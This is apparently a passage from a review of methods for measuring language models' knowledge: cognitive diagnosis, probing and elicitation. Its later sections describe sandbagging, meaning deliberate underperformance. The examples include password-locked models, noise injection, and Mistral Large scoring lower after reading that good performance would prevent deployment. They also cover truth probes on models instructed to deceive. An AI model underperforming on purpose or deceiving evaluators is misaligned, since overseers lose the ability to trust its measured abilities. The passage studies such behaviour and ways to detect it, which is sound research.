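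Experts would need a long time to write a Q-matrix for so many items, so the researchers drafted one from the text. An embedding model turned each question and its worked solution into a single list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A clustering program then sorted the items into 28 groups of at least ten, with a penalty for mixing the benchmark's seven official topics. Each group became a skill, so every item in the draft requires exactly one skill. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, summarised what the items in each group required, and the researchers checked its summaries against typical keywords. The skills have names such as "Solve Equations" and "Circles and Angles".

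The researchers gave each entry in the draft Q-matrix an initial 0.9 probability of being correct, but the language models' answers could then change it. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible skill profiles, too many to check one by one, so their program reconsiders one entry at a time. It compares how well a language model's answers fit with and without a given skill, then draws one of the two options at random, favouring the better fit. It updates each entry of the Q-matrix in the same way. It then re-estimates each item's slip rate from the failures of language models that have all the required skills, and its guessing rate from the successes of the others. The program repeats these steps many times.

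The researchers first tested the method on artificial data that followed the DINA model exactly, with 15 or 30 skills, 1,000 or 2,000 items and 500 to 3,000 test-takers. They replaced a tenth of the entries in the draft Q-matrix with coin flips to test whether the method could correct them. When the slip and guessing rates were both 0.2, it recovered the entire skill profile for at least 97% of test-takers. At rates of 0.3, with 30 skills and 1,000 items, it still classified about 98% of individual skills correctly, but recovered the entire profile for only 51% to 61% of test-takers. With 2,000 items, that share rose above 92%. The largest case took less than seven minutes.

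On the real data, the average guessing rate was 0.15 and the average slip rate was 0.53, though the paper's notation is inconsistent. Liu, Xu and Gu define c as the probability of success given mastery, so the slip rate should be 1 − c, but they later call c the slip parameter and report its average as 0.53. If 0.53 were the success rate, the slip rate would be 0.47. They also report a correlation of −0.88 between c and the proportion of language models that got each item right. A success rate should correlate positively with that proportion, so the negative correlation supports reading 0.53 as the slip rate.

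These rates make the real data harder to interpret than the simulations. The difference between the success rates of test-takers with and without the required skills was 0.6 or 0.4 in the simulated data, but averages only 0.32 in the real data. In a dataset of pupils' answers to fraction problems that is widely used in psychometrics, it is about 0.80. With 28 skills and only 903 items, many of the language models' profiles probably contain errors even if the DINA model is right. The researchers also cite a theorem that guarantees accurate estimates as the data grow, but it requires every possible profile to occur among the test-takers. A group of 2,765 language models cannot meet that condition. The simulated groups with 30 skills could not meet it either, yet the method often worked well for them.

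Ranking language models by the average of their 28 mastery probabilities gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). Liu, Xu and Gu take this as support for their estimates. The close match also means average mastery adds very little information beyond accuracy, so the method's value has to come from differences between skills.

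Some of those differences are large. The DeepSeek models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 on vector operations, while the Qwen models scored between about 0.55 and 0.75 on nearly every skill. Across all the language models, mastery was lowest for modular arithmetic, at 0.31, and highest for integer constraints and common divisors, at 0.50. Surprisingly, models based on LLaMA-2 did better than those based on the newer LLaMA-3. They were also more accurate, so DINA did not create the anomaly. The filter may have, since it removed all language models below 5% and could have left only the best LLaMA-2 variants.

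The researchers do not report whether the profiles predict answers left out of the fit, or whether DINA fits better than a single-ability IRT model. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the detail in the profiles is real.

### Mastered skills that fail half the time

An average slip rate of 0.53 implies that language models with all the skills an item requires still get it wrong 53% of the time on average. One explanation is that they have the skills but often make mistakes in applying them. Competition problems take many steps, and a language model that gets each of seven steps right 90% of the time will solve the problem only 48% of the time.

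Another explanation is that the Q-matrix omits some required skills. Suppose an item requires both algebra and geometry, but the Q-matrix lists only algebra. The true slip rate is 0.1, the true guessing rate is 0.2, and 40% of the language models that know algebra also know geometry. The success rate among those that know algebra is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Fitting DINA would therefore give a slip rate of 0.52 instead of 0.1.

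An unnecessary requirement in the Q-matrix inflates the estimated guessing rate instead. If an item needs only algebra but the Q-matrix also lists geometry, language models that know algebra but not geometry will usually answer correctly, and DINA will count their correct answers as guesses. This could partly explain the guessing rate of 0.15, which is high for questions that offer no answer choices and mostly ask for a number or an expression.

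Mistakes in the Q-matrix also affect the profiles. Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, deleted combinations of skills from a Q-matrix and found that DINA then often misclassified test-takers whose profiles contained those combinations. Junker and Sijtsma had already warned that "genuine slipping and guessing behavior might be the least important reason" for unexpected answers. The other possible reasons they listed included an inadequate Q-matrix, poor wording, and test-takers who use a different method.

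The MATH data contain clear signs of such mistakes. Liu, Xu and Gu examined 45 items in detail and found that some changes to the draft made sense. For example, the program added "Solve Equations" to a problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve, which involves solving an equation. But a problem about the determinant of a small system of equations ended up with seven required skills, including "Game Theory with Integers" and "Word Problem with Percentage". The researchers call these additions noise. DINA would treat a language model that lacked any one of the seven skills as able to solve the problem only by guessing.

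The skills are also very broad. They come from groups of similar texts, and two problems can resemble each other without requiring the same knowledge. For example, the skill "Domains and Integer Counting" covers both finding the smallest number for which a square root is defined and reading the coefficients of a fraction off its graph. A language model could easily do one and not the other.

The correlation of −0.88 suggests a further explanation, that the slip rate is standing in for difficulty. DINA has no difficulty parameter, so if an easy equation and a hard one both require only "Solve Equations", DINA counts the same language models as able to solve both, and the higher failure rate on the hard equation has to appear as a higher slip rate. Some negative correlation is inevitable, since more slips mean fewer right answers, but one this strong means that slip rates alone account for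 about three quarters of the variation in accuracy between items (0.88² = 0.77). If the skills explained most of what makes items hard, the differences in accuracy would depend more on which skills an item required.

An average slip rate of 0.53 is therefore poor evidence that language models know how to solve the problems they get wrong. Some failures may be real slips, but unlisted skill requirements and differences in difficulty would produce the same figure. Running each item many times would help distinguish these explanations. A language model that executes its skills unreliably should solve the same problem on some runs and miss it on others, while one that lacks an unlisted skill should fail almost every time. The response matrix contains only one score per language model per item, so we cannot use it to distinguish these cases.

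### Skill profiles without slip parameters

Some researchers use a Q-matrix but leave out slips and guesses. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, present FinCDM, a framework for testing what language models know about finance. Three annotators each wrote one question per concept for 70 concepts from China's accountancy examination, for a total of 210 questions. The researchers tested 30 language models. Each model answered every question ten times, with a limit of 64 tokens per answer, and the researchers averaged the scores.

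FinCDM uses a Q-matrix, as DINA does, but estimates mastery by matrix co-factorization. It finds a small number of hidden skills that approximately reproduce both the response matrix and the Q-matrix, then combines them into a mastery score for each language model on each concept. This method has no parameters for slips (failing despite mastery) or guesses (succeeding without it). Averaging ten answers reduces the effect of random errors, but it does not help if a language model consistently fails because 64 tokens are too few to work out the answer.

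The mastery scores differ from accuracy much more than in the MATH study. Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered if its score is above 0.9. GLM-4 had mastered 40 concepts, more than any other language model, with an accuracy of only 63%. One version of Doubao had mastered 34 with an accuracy of 84%, and GPT-4 had mastered 25 with an accuracy of 63%. These gaps could reflect real differences in how each language model's knowledge is spread across the concepts. They could also be largely noise, since each concept has about three questions and a small difference in score can move a concept across the cut-off.

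As a check, the researchers looked at two concepts that, according to FinCDM, Claude 3.5 had not mastered. The model had answered all three questions on each concept incorrectly. Five auditing experts then labelled the questions without seeing the original labels, and four assigned every question to the expected concept. This agreement supports the Q-matrix but does not show that Claude 3.5 lacked the knowledge. How strongly three wrong answers indicate missing knowledge depends on the slip and guessing rates, which FinCDM does not estimate.

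The researchers also report that their method reproduced the observed answers with 94% accuracy, compared with 75% for the best alternative. These figures measure how well the hidden skills summarise the response matrix, and summarising it is easier than predicting answers to new questions.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on new questions. They combined a Q-matrix with multidimensional IRT, a version of item response theory with several abilities. They listed 35 abilities for mathematics, including areas of knowledge such as algebra and processes such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model tagged each question with the abilities it required. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities but only a tenth of the tags, and corrected any systematic errors they found.

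The framework represents each ability as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no skill. For every ability an item requires, it subtracts the item's difficulty from the language model's ability and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination. A small neural network combines these values into a probability of success, constrained so that a higher ability never lowers the prediction. A hard item can therefore have a low success rate without a high slip rate, which avoids one of DINA's problems. But the framework has no slip or guessing parameters, so it cannot distinguish a language model that lacks an ability from one that has it but often fails to use it.

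The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 language models from 90% of the items in a benchmark and predicted the answers to the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the framework scored between 0.80 and 0.89. When the new items came from a different mathematics benchmark, it scored between 0.77 and 0.86. An IRT model with one ability scored exactly 0.50 because the researchers gave all new items the same difficulty, so its predictions did not vary between them. Mean accuracy scored 0.50 in the test by Truong and colleagues for the same reason. The framework, with its 35 abilities, could do better because the tags distinguish the items, though some of that advantage may come from tags that mark an item as hard for every language model.

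Estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks also tended to agree. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in all three benchmarks, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. This is encouraging, but differences in general mathematical ability between language models would produce similar correlations even if the estimates did not distinguish one ability from another. The evidence would be stronger if algebra estimates from one benchmark predicted algebra estimates from another better than geometry estimates did.

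The number of items per skill also limits what these methods can measure. Zhang and colleagues found that when an ability had fewer than ten relevant items, ability estimates agreed poorly with accuracy on those items. By that standard, FinCDM's three questions per concept are too few to diagnose any one concept reliably.

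## Probing: reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

Probing estimates what a language model knows by applying a small classifier to its activations instead of looking at its answers. A probe gives a score for one model on one item without needing other models for comparison, whereas a slip parameter describes test-takers in general. The main weakness of probing is that the classifier may find information in the activations that the network never uses.

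### The case for looking inside

The argument for probing starts with how developers train language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may output errors the raters can't detect. Information about what is true still helps a network predict text, so the network may represent the truth even when its output is false. More test questions would not reveal this, because a fact that a model represents but never outputs, or conceals by sandbagging, looks the same in a response matrix as a fact it lacks.

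Asking the model about itself does not solve the problem. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. This is a reason not to rely on a model's stated answers alone, but it does not by itself justify examining internal activations, because sentence probabilities are also outputs.

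### How a linear probe works

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations indicate what kind of help a request needs, for example whether the answer depends on outside information. A language model has a series of layers, each of which computes a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers, for every token. Before the model produced any output, the researchers recorded these lists at the last token of the request, where the activations can draw on all of it.

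If h is the list of activations from one layer, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, b, and converts the total into a probability, p, with the same logistic function that item response theory uses. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is close to 1 for requests that need outside information and close to 0 for the rest, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Choo and colleagues trained a probe for every layer on 1,600 labelled requests and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of 160.

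Researchers keep probes as simple as a weighted sum because a weighted sum can do little more than read out what the network has already computed. A powerful classifier given the text "Is 22+59=237?" could learn to do the addition itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the language model.

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training examples, so it must be tested on new material. Choo and colleagues tested theirs on 920 new requests, including 400 from held-back subject areas and 200 from other benchmarks. The probes classified all three yes-or-no properties correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests, depending on the language model. Another 220 requests had misleading wording. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live data, but the requested number was already in the text. On these requests, the probes beat the best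 text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points, so they were not just relying on keywords. They also did better than the language models' own classifications, but the comparison was uneven because the probes had 1,600 labelled examples and the prompts contained four.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). Truong and colleagues used the same measure to test the Rasch model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. If a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it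 at 0.83, although a rule that accepts statements scoring above 0.5 would then accept none of them.

### Truth directions and their problems

Burns and colleagues trained a truth probe without any labels. They ran the network on each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and had the probe give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

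The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't assign 0.5 to both. Across five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80% to 71%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

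Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this formula does not single out truth. For any property of a question that is either present (h = 1) or absent (h = 0), setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film reviews. Many of the resulting probes identified the added word perfectly, while accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to chance.

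Labels remove that ambiguity, but a probe trained on them can still fail on new kinds of statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 on labelled true and false statements and tested on topics left out of training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation: language models contain several truth directions (patterns of activation that separate true from false), and some work in every domain while others work in only one. A probe trained on a narrow set of statements could easily learn a direction that works only in that domain.

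### Knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier can recognise that an answer is wrong without any information about which answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge separately for each question. They list the plausible answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

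K is similar to an AUC for a single question and equals 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The scores can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

The researchers compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the known correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

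The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the language model had answered correctly. For each question, the model's first-choice answer served as the correct example. The incorrect example came from sampling the model's answers, at a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common, until a wrong one appeared.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

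| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, the probability of calling it correct does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. Yet every probe score is below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers.

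The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. The share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the probability of generating the answer to be below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

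In these tests, the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The definition requires the internal score to beat all external scores, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. None of the three used the 2,000 labelled examples that trained the probe, and researchers disagree about how much of the missing knowledge a better use of output probabilities would reveal. The probe's results on answers that the model never generated are harder to dismiss. Its training examples paired the model's preferred answer with a less typical one, so any shortcut it learned should have been to favour likely answers. That shortcut would have lowered the ranking of these very unlikely answers.

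### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Three of the same researchers later studied a related gap without using activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text, and as known if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions ask in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

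GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning these models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test independently with probability 0.8 would seem to encode 96% of facts but know only 41%. The difference between producing and recognising answers to reverse questions is better evidence of a recall problem, although recognition is also easier because the model can eliminate wrong options.

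Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps even with simple factual questions that involve no steps. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one benchmark was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. A short list of related facts from the model's reasoning recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that, in the right context, a model may output some knowledge that seems accessible only through its internals. In *Inside-Out*, the failures across 1,000 samples came from one prompt per question that asked for only the answer, so they don't show that the model could never produce those answers.

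### A medical test with a much larger gap

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 described a hazard and 256 were harmless. The researchers asked the model to assess each case and used a program to search its replies for phrases such as "call 911". By this count, the model caught 65 hazards, or 45.1%, and raised false alarms on 40 harmless cases. Linear probes trained on the doctors' labels separated the two groups with an AUROC of 98.2% at the best layer. The researchers subtracted 45.1% from 98.2% and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

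The two percentages measure different things. The detection rate covers only the hazards and depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A model that flagged every message would catch 100% of hazards, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it couldn't tell hazards from harmless cases. A model that ranked every hazard above every harmless case could still catch only 45% of hazards if it raised the alarm too rarely.

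Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, while 281 of the model's 400 replies (70%) were right. We can also calculate an AUC for the replies, which for a yes-or-no output is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of harmless cases passed, or (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65. Either way the gap is large, but well below 53 points.

The phrase-matching program caused some of the remaining gap because it missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised the detection rate to 72.9%, so the model had actually flagged about half of the hazards it was counted as missing.

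The probe's score may also overstate the model's medical knowledge. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source of each case would correctly label 92% of the hazards and 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUC of about 0.83. The probe on the earliest layer, where the network had done little processing, already scored 0.96, which suggests that wording alone separated most of the cases. A text-only classifier, like those Choo and colleagues used, would have tested this directly.

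Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while the models wrote their replies. They tested Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to find features associated with hazards and set them to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. The table gives the best result for each method.

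| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Average difference, layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Average difference, layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Adding the difference at layer 23 worked best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random comparison at that strength. They scored these tests with the original phrase-matching program, so some apparent corrections may have been only changes in wording. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to act on it. The results are equally consistent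 with the probe having mostly read surface features of the text, because changing those features would probably not improve the model's medical judgement.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

The general objection to probing is that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Much of that information comes straight from the input, and the network may not use it. Researchers have several ways to check whether it does.

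One check is a control task, in which the researcher gives words random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If the probe does nearly as well as it does on the real labels, it is probably memorising words. Another check uses facts that the model has never encountered. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For the smallest model, probe scores were 80% and 83% on questions from two parts of the training data, but 61% and 64% on two sets of questions about later events. The drop suggests that the probes depend on what the model has learned, but it may be exaggerated because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of three models ever got right.

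Testing a probe on new material does not show what it tracks if two explanations still predict the same labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded models for telling an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for a version of Gemma that always lied to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a copy of the input. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found a similar problem with published truth probes, which fell below chance, with one exception, on a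 test that separated truth from compliance with instructions.

To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers have to remove it and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

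Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 9% and 1%. The model therefore seems to use some of the features the probe uses, but the probe's weights poorly indicate which ones. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statements were true. *Inside-Out* includes no such test, so its probes show that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model uses this difference when it answers.

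A failed probe can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a network that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but they no longer affected the answer.

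## Elicitation: finding out what a model can do by drawing it out

In elicitation, an evaluator changes the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools or the training, and checks whether a language model's answers improve. IRT and cognitive diagnosis models instead start from answers the model has already given, and a probe reads the activations behind them. If elicitation improves the answers, the original test may have missed an ability, although some methods can also teach a model the skill they were meant to reveal. When the answers don't improve, the ability may be absent, or the evaluator may not have found the right conditions.

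### Capability as a disposition

The case for intervening starts from the view that capabilities are dispositions. Voudouris and colleagues express what an evaluator should measure as

p(v | π, θ)

The quantity to estimate is the probability of a behaviour v, such as a right answer, given the conditions π and the unobserved properties θ of the system. To measure arithmetic ability, an evaluator would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and record how often the model succeeds at each setting. The result is a curve, or a number taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model usually succeeds.

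A capability describes how a model's behaviour varies with the difficulty of the task, and a propensity describes how it varies with incentives. In these terms, a sandbagging model has a low success rate because of its incentives, not because the task is too hard. An evaluator could look for sandbagging by keeping the questions the same and changing the apparent consequences of a high score.

Harding and Sharadin start from the distinction between competence and performance. They define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning whenever the task best explains its output.

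One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test, repeats the procedure under several sets of conditions, and judges the model by the conditions in which it does best.

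This test works poorly against sandbagging. A model that always output the correct sum plus one would pass both checks, so the evaluator would conclude it had tried to add and failed, even though it was probably computing the right sum. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests are sometimes inadequate, which is one reason they also allow tests of a model's internal states.

Harding and Sharadin use a model's best result as the measure of its capability. Voudouris and colleagues object that elicitation samples only a small set of conditions that people have thought to try, and that it can't distinguish behaviour that appears only under contrived provocation from behaviour that would appear widely. Their objection is mainly to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It is weaker when a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon,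 because one reliable way of getting that help is enough to cause harm. For predicting everyday performance, results across the full range of conditions are more useful than the best result alone.

### Prompts, samples, tools and training

The easiest way to draw out an ability is to change the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it receives, and possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to test its French vocabulary, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the vocabulary. Ordinary prompts can also hide abilities. The paper cites a finding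 by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples mainly get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking for intermediate steps makes the model more likely to succeed once it tries. They would let evaluators choose the best prompt for each model. HELM, a framework for comparing language models, instead uses the same prompts for every model, and its developers regard prompting as part of the user's behaviour. The disagreement is partly about whether an evaluator wants to know what a model can do or what a typical user will get from it.

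Repeated sampling gives a model several attempts. If it solves a problem on a proportion p of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Repeated sampling is therefore informative only when the correct answer is hard to guess, and it is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the samples.

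Voudouris and colleagues treat a model with tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, as a different system from the model alone, just as a glass in a protective box differs from an unprotected one. An evaluator can test either system but has to state which one the result describes.

Fine-tuning, further training on a relatively small set of examples, is the most powerful of these methods and the hardest to interpret. Strictly speaking, it creates a new model. Harding and Sharadin argue that it still provides indirect evidence about the original model if it needs very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computation could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

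Training may teach a model a skill rather than draw out one it already has. A single worked example is unlikely to teach a model to program, but it can be enough for a narrow task. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one successful game of tic-tac-toe against a program that always plays the same way, and in most cases the models' success rate rose to nearly 100%. The models could win every time by repeating the moves in the example.

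A similar debate concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies problems by a model's chance of solving them within a limited computing budget, from effectively zero to reliably high. Training that raises the success rate from 10% to 80% has probably made an existing ability more reliable, while a rise from effectively zero is more likely to reflect a new skill. But a model that is sandbagging could fail every time at a task it can already do, so a rise from zero is weaker evidence of a new skill if the model may have been sandbagging.

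### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a specific password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability there is for the elicitation method to recover without it. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

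For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. With enough good examples, the model was nearly as accurate without the password as with it on every task except explaining errors in code. Examples written by Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised accuracy above Llama 7B's own but often left it far below accuracy with the password, and more examples did not close the gap.

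Training on one school subject or type of problem usually restored performance on others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject in which the model had not been underperforming did much less. Elicitation therefore required examples from at least part of the area in which the model was underperforming.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but not examples of good ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors when the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did worse on competition mathematics, where the model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

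These experiments are encouraging, but a model that sandbags for other reasons could be harder to unlock. In a test with very small networks, unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the lock was part of the original training as when it was added later. Password-locked models also can't show how much tools or extensive training would add to a model's abilities.

### Adding noise to a model's weights

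Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs no examples. They added random numbers to a model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Random damage should rarely improve a model that is already doing its best, but it might disrupt whatever is holding back a sandbagging model. They tested about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio:

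φ = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 across the models and benchmarks when models were not sandbagging, and from 1.18 to 10.3 when they were. A classifier that used only this ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy in models it was not trained on, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier.

Some of the largest ratios may overstate how much ability the noise recovered. The ratio of 10.3 came from a model told to answer multiple-choice science questions incorrectly. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, its accuracy without noise must have been below 10%. Guessing at random among four options would score 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5. Such a ratio would still be a sign of sandbagging, but it would not be evidence that the model knew the science.

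The result for Mistral Large is harder to explain in this way. Nobody had told it to underperform, but a note in its files said that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test. It solved 20 of 30 school-level problems, which have numerical answers that are hard to guess. With noise added, two versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Choosing the best of about 500 runs favours lucky scores, but the same procedure gave a ratio of only 1.08 when the note instead said that poor performance would be penalised, compared with 1.52 in the sandbagging case.

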